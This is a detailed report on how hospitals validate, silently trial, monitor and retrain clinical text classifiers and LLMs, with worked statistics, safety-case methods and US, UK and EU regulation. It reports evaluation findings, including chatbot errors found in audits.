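A hospital cannot learn from a published study how well a classifier will work on its own notes and with its own staff, so it has to test the classifier locally. Published tests of this kind are rare. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* reviewed 226 studies of software that processes cancer notes, and 224 had tested the software only in research settings. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers have evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the 1,357 medical AI devices of all kinds that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe a major gap in local evidence of performance,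 fairness and safety.

### Local validation step by step

Before testing, the hospital should write down whose text the classifier reads, which labels it assigns, who acts on them and how soon. A clinic might write that the classifier moves messages needing an answer within two hours to the top of the queue, and that nurses read all other messages the same day, so that an urgent message the classifier misses waits hours rather than days. The hospital should also set the minimum sensitivity and the maximum number of alerts before testing, because people easily find reasons to accept a disappointing result once they have seen it.

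Next, the hospital draws a sample of its own text from the past few months. A random sample would waste effort, because 1,000 messages might include only 40 urgent ones. The hospital can instead sample more heavily from messages that the classifier flags and those with alarming words such as "overdose". It still needs some messages that look harmless, because the classifier's worst misses may be among them. It should also keep any text that the software fails to process, as happened with some of the Duke operation notes, and count it as unread, because dropping it would overstate the system's performance.

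Clinicians then label the sample without seeing the classifier's output or knowing why each message was chosen. In the Medicaid study by Basu and colleagues, the three physicians also made their first labels without seeing one another's, and a senior physician settled any disagreement that a majority vote did not. The researchers kept ambiguous messages in the test. Removing messages that physicians disagree about would make any classifier look better.

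*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when labellers see a model's output, their agreement can rise much more than their accuracy. Seventeen research staff at a Boston hospital group graded side effects of cancer immunotherapy from 20 notes, sometimes with suggestions from an LLM. With suggestions, agreement between them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. The share of reviews with all six current grades correct rose only from 19.4% to 25.9%. The researchers think the staff probably anchored on the suggestions. If a hospital tested the LLM against labels made this way, it would partly be comparing the LLM with itself.

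The labelled sample contains a higher proportion of urgent messages than the full set, so the hospital has to weight the results. In a hypothetical example, a clinic received 20,000 messages in three months, and clinicians labelled 1,000 of them. Each labelled message gets a weight equal to the total number of messages in its group divided by the number labelled in that group.

| | Messages | Labelled | Urgent among labelled | Weight | Estimated urgent |
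|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| Not flagged, alarming word | 3,000 | 300 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| Not flagged, no alarming word | 15,000 | 300 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,000 | 136 | – | 800 |

Sensitivity appears to be 120 of 136, or 88%, without weights, but it is 600 of 800, or 75%, with them. The weighted estimate depends heavily on the single urgent message in the third group. It would be 80% if the clinicians had found none there and 67% if they had found three. A clinic that wants a more precise estimate should therefore label more of the messages that look harmless.

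If the clinic wants a threshold other than the developer's, it needs two labelled sets, one to choose the threshold and one to measure how well it performs. The second set is needed because the threshold that performs best on the first does so partly by chance. The two sets should also come from different patients. Basu and colleagues report that 41 of their 1,679 test patients (2.4%) also had messages in the training data, and they repeated the analysis without this overlap.

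The same test should include a simple keyword search, because a hospital may otherwise pay for a model that adds little. Gallifant and colleagues found that a search with 779 terms detected side effects at least as well as some of the LLM systems they tried, although it could not grade them.

### The silent run

In a silent trial, the classifier processes live text where the hospital plans to use it, but the clinicians treating patients do not see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this stage has received less attention than development or formal clinical trials.

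A silent trial can reveal a loss of accuracy that a test on old notes does not. Gallifant and colleagues' system detected current side effects with an F1 of 0.92 on 263 past notes. In a three-month silent trial on 884 notes in 2025, its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The trial figures also include labels for the cause of the side effect and for how certain the doctor was, but those labels had scored 0.92 and 0.93 on the past notes, so including them probably explains little of the drop. The researchers attribute the drop to newer note templates, changes in wording and a wider range of patients. Both tests used notes from the same hospital group, so the drop could be larger at another hospital.

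The live system can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Notes may arrive too late, or the software may read the wrong field. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive health, lists data availability, timing, calibration and the number of alerts among the checks for this stage. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS project used results from its silent testing to choose the software's settings.

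How long a classifier needs to be tested before use depends on how rare the label is. If a clinic receives 100 messages a day and 1% are urgent, three months yield about 90 urgent messages. If the classifier flags 72 of those 90, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. Someone also has to label the unflagged messages, or a weighted sample of them, to determine how many urgent messages the classifier missed.

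A silent trial cannot show what staff will do with the output. The Wisconsin opioid screener's silent test did not reveal that clinicians would dismiss most of its alerts. A small live pilot should therefore follow the silent trial. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that a person approve the outputs during the pilot and that staff have a tested way of working without the software.

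Hospitals have little guidance on testing and monitoring these classifiers. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes huge variation in how researchers conduct silent trials and what they measure. A claim that a classifier passed a silent trial therefore means little unless the hospital or vendor also says how many true cases there were, who labelled them and what result would have counted as failure.

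### Accuracy in subgroups

A classifier can work well on average but badly for some groups of patients. In a study in HealTAC's *Book of Abstracts* (2026), Alex and colleagues tested a rule-based program that looks for 24 brain conditions in radiology reports. They used about 2,400 expert-labelled reports from five Scottish health boards. F1 was 0.917 for patients aged 70 or over but 0.776 for those under 50, and it ranged from 0.861 to 0.981 across the health boards.

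The researchers point out that reports on younger patients contain more hedged language. The mix of diseases may also matter. The program did well on common findings, such as brain shrinkage, and much worse on rare ones, and older patients probably have more of the common findings. Comparing the age groups on one condition at a time would help separate the two explanations, which call for different remedies.

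There is less evidence on race. In the same volume, Agarwal and colleagues cite research showing that American doctors disproportionately use negative descriptions in notes about Black patients, so the notes may differ by race before a classifier processes them. They plan to test whether a classifier's prediction changes when the same psychiatric note is given different demographic labels, but they have only preliminary results.

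Most studies are too small to show how well a tool works for particular groups of patients. Basu and colleagues included 62 Hispanic patients, or 3.7% of the sample, compared with 29% of Medicaid patients nationally. At the study's average rates, those 62 would have sent about 74 messages, six of them hazardous. If a tool caught three of the six, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 19% to 81%, so it would be unclear whether the tool catches most hazardous messages from Hispanic patients or misses most of them.

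The researchers attach a warning to any subgroup with fewer than 30 hazards. Even 30 is few: if a tool caught 15 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 33% to 67%. To estimate the difference between two groups to within 10 percentage points when sensitivity is about 80%, a study needs about 123 hazards in each group. At the hazard rate in the Medicaid study, that means labelling about 1,500 messages per group. A hospital can reach that number by sampling small groups more heavily or by pooling data with other hospitals. Until it does, it should report the interval, because finding "no significant difference" in a group with six cases is not evidence of equal accuracy.

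### Changing the wording but not the facts

Testers can get more out of a small sample by rewriting each message in a different style and running both versions through the classifier. Both should get the same label, because the symptoms are the same. For example, "I've had tightness in my chest since this morning, worse on the stairs" might become "ok so my chest is SO tight since this mornin, stairs are a nightmare".

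*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested four LLMs by making nine kinds of change to their input, including typos, extra spaces, uncertain or colourful language, and swapped or missing signs of the patient's gender. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that the changes made the models 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage at home, with colourful language having the largest effect. The models also made about 7% more errors for female patients, even when the researchers removed all signs of gender. The models may have inferred gender from other details, or the women's conditions may have been harder to judge.

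The typos and extra spaces simulated messages from patients who speak limited English or are less used to computers. Real messages from such patients would be a better test because the patients may also use different words for a symptom or give its details in a different order.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that LLMs changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when gender or style changed. A larger comparison, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and about 226,000 answers from five LLMs on whether a patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. When the texts used colourful language, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points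 for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B.

An LLM wrote the new versions and may have changed how serious a case sounded, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Across all four kinds of change in gender or tone, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this part of the comparison is unfair because choosing cases where their majority answer did not change almost guarantees that they will look stable. The LLMs' losses are more informative, although all five models are old by now.

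In the 2025 study, altered wording made the models more likely to recommend too little care. In the 2026 study, the models recommended too much care even on the original texts, and often more so after the wording changed. The studies used different reference answers and different mixes of models and texts, so each result could be correct for its own setting. A clinic cannot assume that a new model will err towards too much care rather than too little when a patient writes informally.

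Suppose a clinic's classifier flags 170 of 200 urgent messages, but only 158 after the clinic adds typos to them. It no longer flags 15 of the original 170, but it flags three that it had missed. If typos were equally likely to change a label in either direction, a split as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. The test is this sensitive because it compares each message with its own altered copy, which removes the effect of differences between patients. For an LLM, the clinic should also run the original messages twice, since some answers may change even when the text does not.

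### What reporting guidelines require

Two guidelines set out what researchers should report about systems like these. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers have to describe where the data came from, which patients they included, how they defined the outcome, how they chose the sample size and how they handled missing data. They also have to report the model's performance, including its calibration, and how they dealt with fairness between groups. DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in live care. Researchers also have to report who used the system, what training those users received, how often they followed its advice, and what errors and harms occurred.

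Neither guideline sets a minimum accuracy, and a completed checklist does not prove that a paper is correct. Basu and colleagues followed both guidelines, but their paper still contains inconsistent message lengths, which readers can spot because the reporting is full. It gives a mean of 28 words in one place, and a median of 38 with an upper quartile of 72 in another. These figures cannot describe the same messages, because the reported quartiles require a mean of at least 32.

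Following the guidelines also does not make up for missing evidence. The Medicaid study followed DECIDE-AI, but it was retrospective and no clinician used the tools, so it provided no evidence of how staff would respond to the alerts. A hospital can use the two checklists to question a vendor, but it then has to judge the answers.

### Watching inputs, outputs and accuracy

After launch, a hospital can monitor the text going in, the labels coming out, and whether the labels are right.

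Inputs are the easiest to monitor. Software can track the length of notes, the share of words that did not occur in the training data, the number of missing headings and the number of notes it failed to read. This monitoring needs no labels and can raise an alarm the same day. It would have detected the sudden change in vocabulary when Latrobe's emergency department introduced new records software. But many changes in the text are harmless, and monitoring inputs cannot detect concept shift, when the same text starts to need a different label.

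Outputs include the share of messages flagged, the distribution of scores and how often staff overrule a label. A sudden fall to zero flags indicates a broken connection, but a gradual loss of accuracy is much harder to detect. Suppose the classifier in the invented inbox described earlier receives 1,000 messages a week and normally flags 135, of which 40 are urgent. If its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, it flags 10 fewer urgent messages, and the total drops to 125. The weekly total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 11, so a drop of 10 in one week would not stand out. With a common alarm limit of three standard deviations, the clinic would need to average about 11 weeks of data to notice the change, and in that time the classifier would miss about 110 more urgent messages than it would have at 80% sensitivity.

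Measuring a classifier's accuracy requires correct labels, which often arrive late, as billing codes do. Some never arrive, such as those for messages that nobody reviews. The classifier can also influence the labels, as it may have done in Kaohsiung. For example, a warning that leads to successful treatment can look like a false alarm because the predicted event never happened.

### Detecting shifts without labels in Toronto

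In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful changes in the data without waiting for labels. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. It used 91 items, such as laboratory results, transfusions and administrative data, from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The items included imaging reports, but the researchers describe no processing of free text, so the study is only indirect evidence about text classifiers.

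The detector runs the model on an earlier group of patients and a more recent one, then compares the two sets of predictions. A statistical test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The researchers chose this combination because it worked best on data they had deliberately altered.

The method detected shifts between patients from different types of hospital, between age groups, and between patients from nursing homes and others. It also detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, but not when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another test. It found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but when the researchers looked at 14 days at a time, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A hospital that compares whole years could therefore miss a shift that lasts only a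 few weeks.

Some of these shifts reduced performance much more for certain groups of patients. After the change in one of the blood tests, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A hospital that monitors only the overall AUROC could miss such a drop, although estimates for small groups also vary more by chance.

The same method could in principle work on a text classifier's scores, because it needs only the model's output, but it too would miss concept shift.

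### Sampling the cases that nobody flagged

Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, measured how many problems staff can miss if they read only what a classifier flags. The chatbot, jAImes, answers questions from the public in Germany. After its first 129 days, a separate LLM, acting as a text classifier, read all 2,035 conversations and rated each as good, partially adequate or inadequate. Staff used its flags to decide which conversations to read.

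It rated 1,803 conversations (88.6%) as good and flagged 212 for review. A reviewer checked the flagged conversations and those with negative user feedback, 224 in total, and passed 45 on to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical events. In one, a user expressed suicidal thoughts shortly after a diagnosis, and the chatbot offered no crisis contacts.

The neurologists then read 100 conversations picked at random from those rated good. Four contained critical safety problems, a rate of 4% with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. All four concerned drugs. In one conversation the chatbot gave an inappropriate recommendation of memantine for dementia in Parkinson's disease, and in another it mistook one medicine for another. Applied to all 1,803 conversations rated good, 4% would mean about 72 with critical problems, and the interval runs from 29 to 177. Review of the flagged conversations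 had found five. (The 4% is not the rate for the chatbot as a whole, because it describes only conversations rated good.)

The share rated good stayed between 86% and 90% every month, including November to February, when the four problem conversations took place. A dashboard of these ratings would have made the system look stable and well-performing.

The estimate has weaknesses. Each neurologist read a different half of the sample, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed, although they discussed borderline cases together. The chatbot's developer is a co-author but took no part in judging the conversations. A sample of 400 conversations with the same rate would have narrowed the interval to about 2.5% to 6.4%, but the neurologists would have had four times as much to read.

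The second LLM was also less useful because it ran only after the 129 days had ended. Nobody could act on the suicidal message when it arrived, and users were anonymous in any case. A clinic that sorts urgent messages should draw its sample every day. It can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, as long as it weights the results accordingly and still reads some messages with very low scores.

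### Retraining and rollback

When accuracy falls, a hospital can retrain the classifier on newer data. Subasri and colleagues found that retraining whenever their detector found a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Using data from the previous 60 days gave the best results, in part because labels took time to arrive. Longer training caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned from older data. The model also got steadily worse at academic hospitals as it was trained on more data from community hospitals.

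The size of the benefit is doubtful. The paper reports that retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model alone. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, which is close to guessing. Yet it scored 0.75 to 0.87 in the disease groups for which the paper lists results. The figure may be a misprint, or it may reflect a few weeks when the unchanged model did very badly. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings using the same period they used to measure the gain. They simulated the retraining on past data, so no hospital relied on the updated models.

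Retraining is also risky when staff have been accepting the classifier's suggestions, because the new labels then contain its mistakes and the next version learns to repeat them. A hospital can reduce this risk by retraining on cases that people labelled without seeing the classifier's suggestions.

Every change needs a new test, including a change to an LLM's prompt or a vendor's switch to a newer model. Testers should compare the old and new versions case by case and read the cases that the new one handles worse, because two versions with the same overall score can make different errors. Suppose each version catches 160 of 200 urgent test messages, but the new one catches 20 that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one caught. If those 20 new misses all describe strokes, the update is dangerous even though sensitivity is 80% for both versions.

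Retesting only the failure that was repaired is also too narrow a check. After the developers of jAImes revised its crisis instructions, they repeated the conversation in which it had offered no help, and it responded as intended. Lange and colleagues say this confirms only that the specific failure was repaired, because other parts of the system had changed too.

A hospital can quickly roll back to the previous version only if it has kept that version in working order, and some LLM vendors withdraw old models. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends planning rollback in advance and suspending a system whose performance leaves set limits. During a suspension, staff need a manual procedure and enough people to carry it out. Restoring the old version does not correct the labels that the faulty one produced. If the software stores the version number with every label,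 staff can find the faulty version's labels and remove any false diagnoses before another clinician or program relies on them.

Little is known about how often hospitals test these classifiers before use or monitor them afterwards. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many proposals for assigning responsibility, collecting feedback and retiring models, but limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor and change models in practice.

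### Incident reports

Staff and patients notice some failures that monitoring misses, and a report from one hospital can warn others that use the same product. ECRI, a US non-profit organisation for patient safety, has collected reports about medical devices since 1972 through its free and confidential Problem Reporting Network. In August 2026, it extended the network to AI errors, so clinicians can now also report wrong AI outputs and near misses, which are errors caught before they reach a patient (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found and publishes a warning when it identifies a hazard.

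ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. The survey is too small and too dependent on impressions to give an error rate. The large share who were unsure suggests that many hospitals cannot tell when their AI tools fail. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* (2026) ranks AI in diagnosis first among the year's patient safety concerns and the failure to recognise and report harm fifth.

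The FDA's public database of device problems, MAUDE, is of limited help. It received over 2 million reports in 2021 but does not record whether a device uses machine learning. *Automating the Identification of Safety Events Involving Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, by Wang, Lyell and colleagues, started from 275 reports involving machine-learning devices that reviewers had found by hand, about 0.005% of the total. About 80% involved imaging and nearly 20% involved signals such as heart tracings, so very few could have involved text classifiers.

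The researchers trained text classifiers to find more of these reports, and the one that did best in testing failed on new data. It used each report's text and the device's brand and type, and reached an F1 of 0.97 on the test set. Among 895,627 newer reports, it flagged 7,707, while three simpler versions flagged 38 to 43 each. Two researchers checked the 52 reports that at least one simpler version had flagged and confirmed 40. Nobody read a sample of the unflagged reports, so the number the classifiers missed is unknown.

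Even a complete collection of reports would not give an error rate, because it would not include how often people used each device. It would also contain more false alarms and visible mistakes than silent misses. A nurse can report a false diagnosis that appears in a patient's record, but if a classifier leaves an urgent message in the ordinary queue and the patient goes to an emergency department elsewhere, the clinic may never find out about the mistake.

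## Safety cases, standards and regulation

Since many missed messages are never discovered, a clinic cannot wait for incident reports to find out whether its classifier is safe. It has to work out in advance how the system could harm patients and whether the protections are good enough. A safety case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Railways, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft had safety cases long before hospital software did.

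### Hazard analysis

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as an urgent message sitting unread in the ordinary queue. A classifier error is only one of its possible causes, so analysts look at the whole process. They follow each piece of information through the system and ask how it could go wrong. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, uses a method called SHARD, which supplies guide words for this. Applied to the label that a classifier sends to a clinic's inbox, they give questions like these:

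- Omission: what if no label arrives, because the software could not read the message?
- Commission: what if the classifier flags a message that needs no quick answer?
- Early or late: what if the label arrives after the nurse has finished with the queue?
- Value: what if the classifier labels an urgent message as routine?

For each answer, the team traces the causes and the effect on the patient, then rates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Severity is easier to rate because clinicians know, for example, what a delayed stroke treatment does, while likelihood is mostly a matter of judgement. NHS England's *Digital clinical safety strategy* (2021) cites a study of 13.7 million incident reports from England and Wales that identified only 2,627 health IT failures, about one in 5,200. The strategy warns that staff under-report such incidents, so a team cannot use that figure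 as a failure rate.

### A safety case for an inbox classifier

The hypothetical clinic described earlier receives 1,000 messages a week, of which 50 are urgent. Its classifier flags 40 of these and 95 others. The top claim of the safety case might be that the classifier is acceptably safe for prioritizing messages from adult patients, provided that one nurse reads flagged messages within an hour and another reads all the rest the same day. The claim has to include the nurses because the classifier misses 10 urgent messages a week and so is not safe by itself.

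| Hazard | Causes | Controls | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent message waits in the ordinary queue | Unusual wording, typos, a symptom mentioned in passing | Second nurse reads all unflagged messages the same day | Local test of sensitivity; reading times from the inbox | 10 urgent messages a week wait for hours |
| A nurse dismisses a flagged urgent message | Most flags are false alarms | Nurse phones the patient if in doubt | Audit of dismissed flags | About 4 a week |
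| A message gets no label | Lost connection, photograph without text | Unread messages go to the top of the queue | Test in which staff disconnect the software | Faults that look like a normal "not urgent" label |
| Accuracy falls unnoticed | New patients, software update | Weekly random sample of unflagged messages | Sampling records | Weeks pass before a gradual fall shows |

The argument is weakest in the first row. Suppose one urgent message in 20 concerns a condition in which a delay of several hours does lasting damage. The classifier misses 520 urgent messages a year, so 26 patients a year with such a condition would wait too long, even if the second nurse recognised every one.

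In the earlier example, the classifier misses 10 messages a week. The second nurse also fails to recognise two of these if they ignore the absence of a flag, and seven if they take it as reassurance. The safety case is worded the same in both situations, with "second nurse reads all unflagged messages" listed as a control.

To find out which figure is right, the clinic would need an independent clinician to reread unflagged messages during a pilot. There would be about 6,900 of these in eight weeks, about 80 of them urgent. Rereading only a weighted sample would reduce the work, but this would still be the most expensive evidence in the table, and a busy clinic is likely to leave it out.

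The clinic could reply that the classifier is an improvement. If every message used to wait in the ordinary queue, 130 patients a year with dangerous conditions waited for hours, compared with 26 now. That is a good reason to use the classifier, as long as the clinic keeps enough staff to read the ordinary queue. If the clinic uses the classifier to justify cutting the second nurse's hours, the comparison no longer holds and the clinic needs to rewrite the safety case.

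### England's standards and AMLAS

Two NHS standards make safety cases compulsory in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. Both must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and produce a safety case report. This division suits a classifier well because the vendor can show that the software handles unreadable messages correctly, but only the clinic can show that a nurse reads the rest of the queue.

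The standards cover health software in general and do not say how to justify a model that has learned its behaviour from data. The University of York published a method for that in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, and each one produces evidence and a piece of the argument:

1. Define the component's role and the safety requirement that the wider system places on it.
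2. Turn that requirement into measurable ones for the model, such as a minimum sensitivity for messages about chest pain, including misspelt ones.
3. Show that the training and test data are suitable for those requirements.
4. Record how the developers built the model and why they chose it.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once it is installed in the live system.

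In the invented clinic, AMLAS would show if a vendor had tested its model only on scripted messages. It would not show if the nurse was overworked, because it starts from a requirement that someone else has set. If the clinic accepted 80% sensitivity because it assumed the nurse would catch most of the cases the model missed, a model could pass all six stages even if that assumption was wrong.

### A telephone agent in NHS hospitals

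Aftab's thesis, also from York, applies hazard analysis and a safety case to a system already in use. The system, given the pseudonym "Hinata", telephones patients after cataract surgery in several NHS trusts and asks about five symptoms, including severe pain and flashing lights. Software transcribes the answers, a text classifier interprets them, and the system decides whether the patient needs a clinical review.

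The analysis found four hazards. The most important is under-referral, in which a patient with a serious complication such as a detached retina is not sent back to the hospital and may lose vision. In workshops, developers and clinicians rated its severity as major and its likelihood as low. The thesis multiplies the two ratings to get a score of 8, although the NHS matrix it uses has a maximum score of 5 and gives this combination a 3. Both scores put the hazard in the same category, where the team should reduce the risk further if it can.

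Aftab used the hazards to derive requirements for the model and its data. The classifier must recognise at least 90% of clinically important answers and detect at least 90% of answers that fall outside what it was trained on. Each symptom needs at least 20 different training phrases. The developers must retrain the model every quarter, or sooner if its accuracy in use drops by more than three percentage points.

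A model that just meets the first requirement still misses one reported symptom in ten. The safety case relies on other controls to catch these errors. The system asks patients to confirm key symptoms and reads back a summary, and two human reviewers check only the calls that the system was uncertain about or that fall into a routine sample. Suppose patients report 100 symptoms, the model confidently misreads 10, and patients correct eight of these when they hear the summary. If reviewers sample one confident call in ten, they will find on average 0.2 of the remaining two errors. The low likelihood score therefore depends mainly on patients who have just had eye surgery noticing errors when a recorded voice reads the summary.

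There is little evidence that the method works. Aftab interviewed three people who knew the system, one technical and two clinical, and analysed the interviews alone. The interviewees found the hazards realistic, but their approval cannot show that the analysis found all the hazards or that patients are safer.

An earlier example in the thesis shows its gaps more openly. It concerns an experimental chatbot that calculates insulin doses for women with diabetes in pregnancy. One hazard is that the chatbot reads a weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms and recommends a gross overdose. The safety case lists several controls but marks one goal as "undeveloped" because nothing yet deals with a model that is confident and wrong. The diagram therefore shows that the top claim is not yet supported.

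### The paperwork objection

Critics say that safety cases turn into paperwork. The people who write them usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence in favour and stop when the document seems complete. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the plane. The official inquiry found that the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

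Hospitals can make the same mistake. A vendor can reuse one safety case for every customer by changing the name on the cover, and a clinical safety officer with many systems to approve may not have time to question it.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case failed because nobody tried to refute it. In a better safety case, they argue, the team makes claims that could prove false, such as "the second nurse recognises at least 80% of the urgent messages that the classifier missed", and names the measurement that would disprove them. Someone outside the project reviews the case, and the team revises it whenever monitoring contradicts an assumption. This is a convincing description of good practice, but it does not show that hospitals work this way, and there is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce harm from health software. The objection is strongest where nobody has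 the authority to refuse approval.

### When a classifier is a medical device in the United States

Safety cases are a requirement of English health standards. Device law is separate, and it depends mainly on what a product is for.

In the US, a 2016 law removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The current FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law's four criteria. To be exempt, software must meet all of them:

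1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or with general medical information.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

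A text classifier easily meets the first two criteria. Under the third, software that gives a single specific output rather than a list of options is normally a device. As of January 2026, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a triage tool to meet. The FDA considers that a professional facing an urgent decision has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation, and notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. Its list of devices includes software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. A classifier that moves possible strokes to the top of an inbox is very similar to such software. It might also fail the third criterion if an unlicensed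 assistant is the first to see the label, because the FDA counts only licensed, registered or certified staff as health professionals. Software that advises patients directly is a device, although the FDA does not enforce every requirement for low-risk products.

The opioid screener in Wisconsin is harder to classify. The guidance is lenient on long-term predictions of heart disease but counts a prediction for the next 24 hours as a device, and a recommendation to consult an addiction specialist during a hospital stay falls somewhere between the two. The answer would depend largely on what the clinician is told. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is not time-critical but is still a device, because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the suggestion or how the training data differed from the validation data.

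The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software twice in January 2026. The version of 6 January replaced the 2022 guidance, which critics had accused of adding conditions that were not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The version of 29 January corrected two pages that still mentioned time-critical decisions under the third criterion. The guidance now covers urgency under the fourth criterion, though several examples still cite both. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. The day after the first revision, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). None of these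 documents is binding, and a developer can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

### Agreed changes

A device that the FDA has reviewed normally needs another review if its maker changes it significantly, which is awkward for a classifier that has to be retrained. The maker can avoid these repeat reviews by getting the changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and the tests that each new version must pass.

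For example, a vendor might agree on a plan with the FDA to retrain its triage model every six months on new messages, and to release the new version only if it catches at least as many urgent messages as the old one in a fixed test set, overall and for each age group. The vendor could then update the model without a new submission. The plan would not cover a new use, such as messages about children. Such plans also protect only the customers of regulated products, because the maker of an exempt tool can change its model at any time unless its contract with the hospital restricts this.

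### The end of federal model cards

Until now, US hospitals have also been able to get information about predictive tools through their electronic record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies this software. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, often called a model card. These include who funded its development, which data it was trained on, how well it performed in validation and how the developer would monitor it. Developers have also had to carry out risk management.

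Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes how both duties end on 28 December 2026 under a rule called HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the agency's 60 certification criteria, but the agency removed only 14 in the final rule. It removed the model card requirement as planned.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the requirement discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule already address the safety of algorithms. Most commenters opposed this part of the proposal. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, and counting how often clinicians open them doesn't measure their usefulness to those staff.

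The argument about the FDA also has a gap, because software that meets the four criteria is outside the agency's device rules. The FDA narrows this gap by recommending that makers of exempt software describe their data, methods and validation results to the clinician, which gives them a reason to publish much of what the model card contained. But the FDA does not check exempt products before sale, and a hospital that wants all 31 facts now has to ask for them in its contract. The lost requirement offered only limited assurance, because vendors wrote the cards themselves and the rule set no minimum accuracy.

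### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring individual patients. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, depending on the harm that a wrong decision could cause. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in these classes before they are sold. EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review.

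The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use such a system must keep its logs and assign competent staff to supervise it. These duties were due to apply in 2026 and 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

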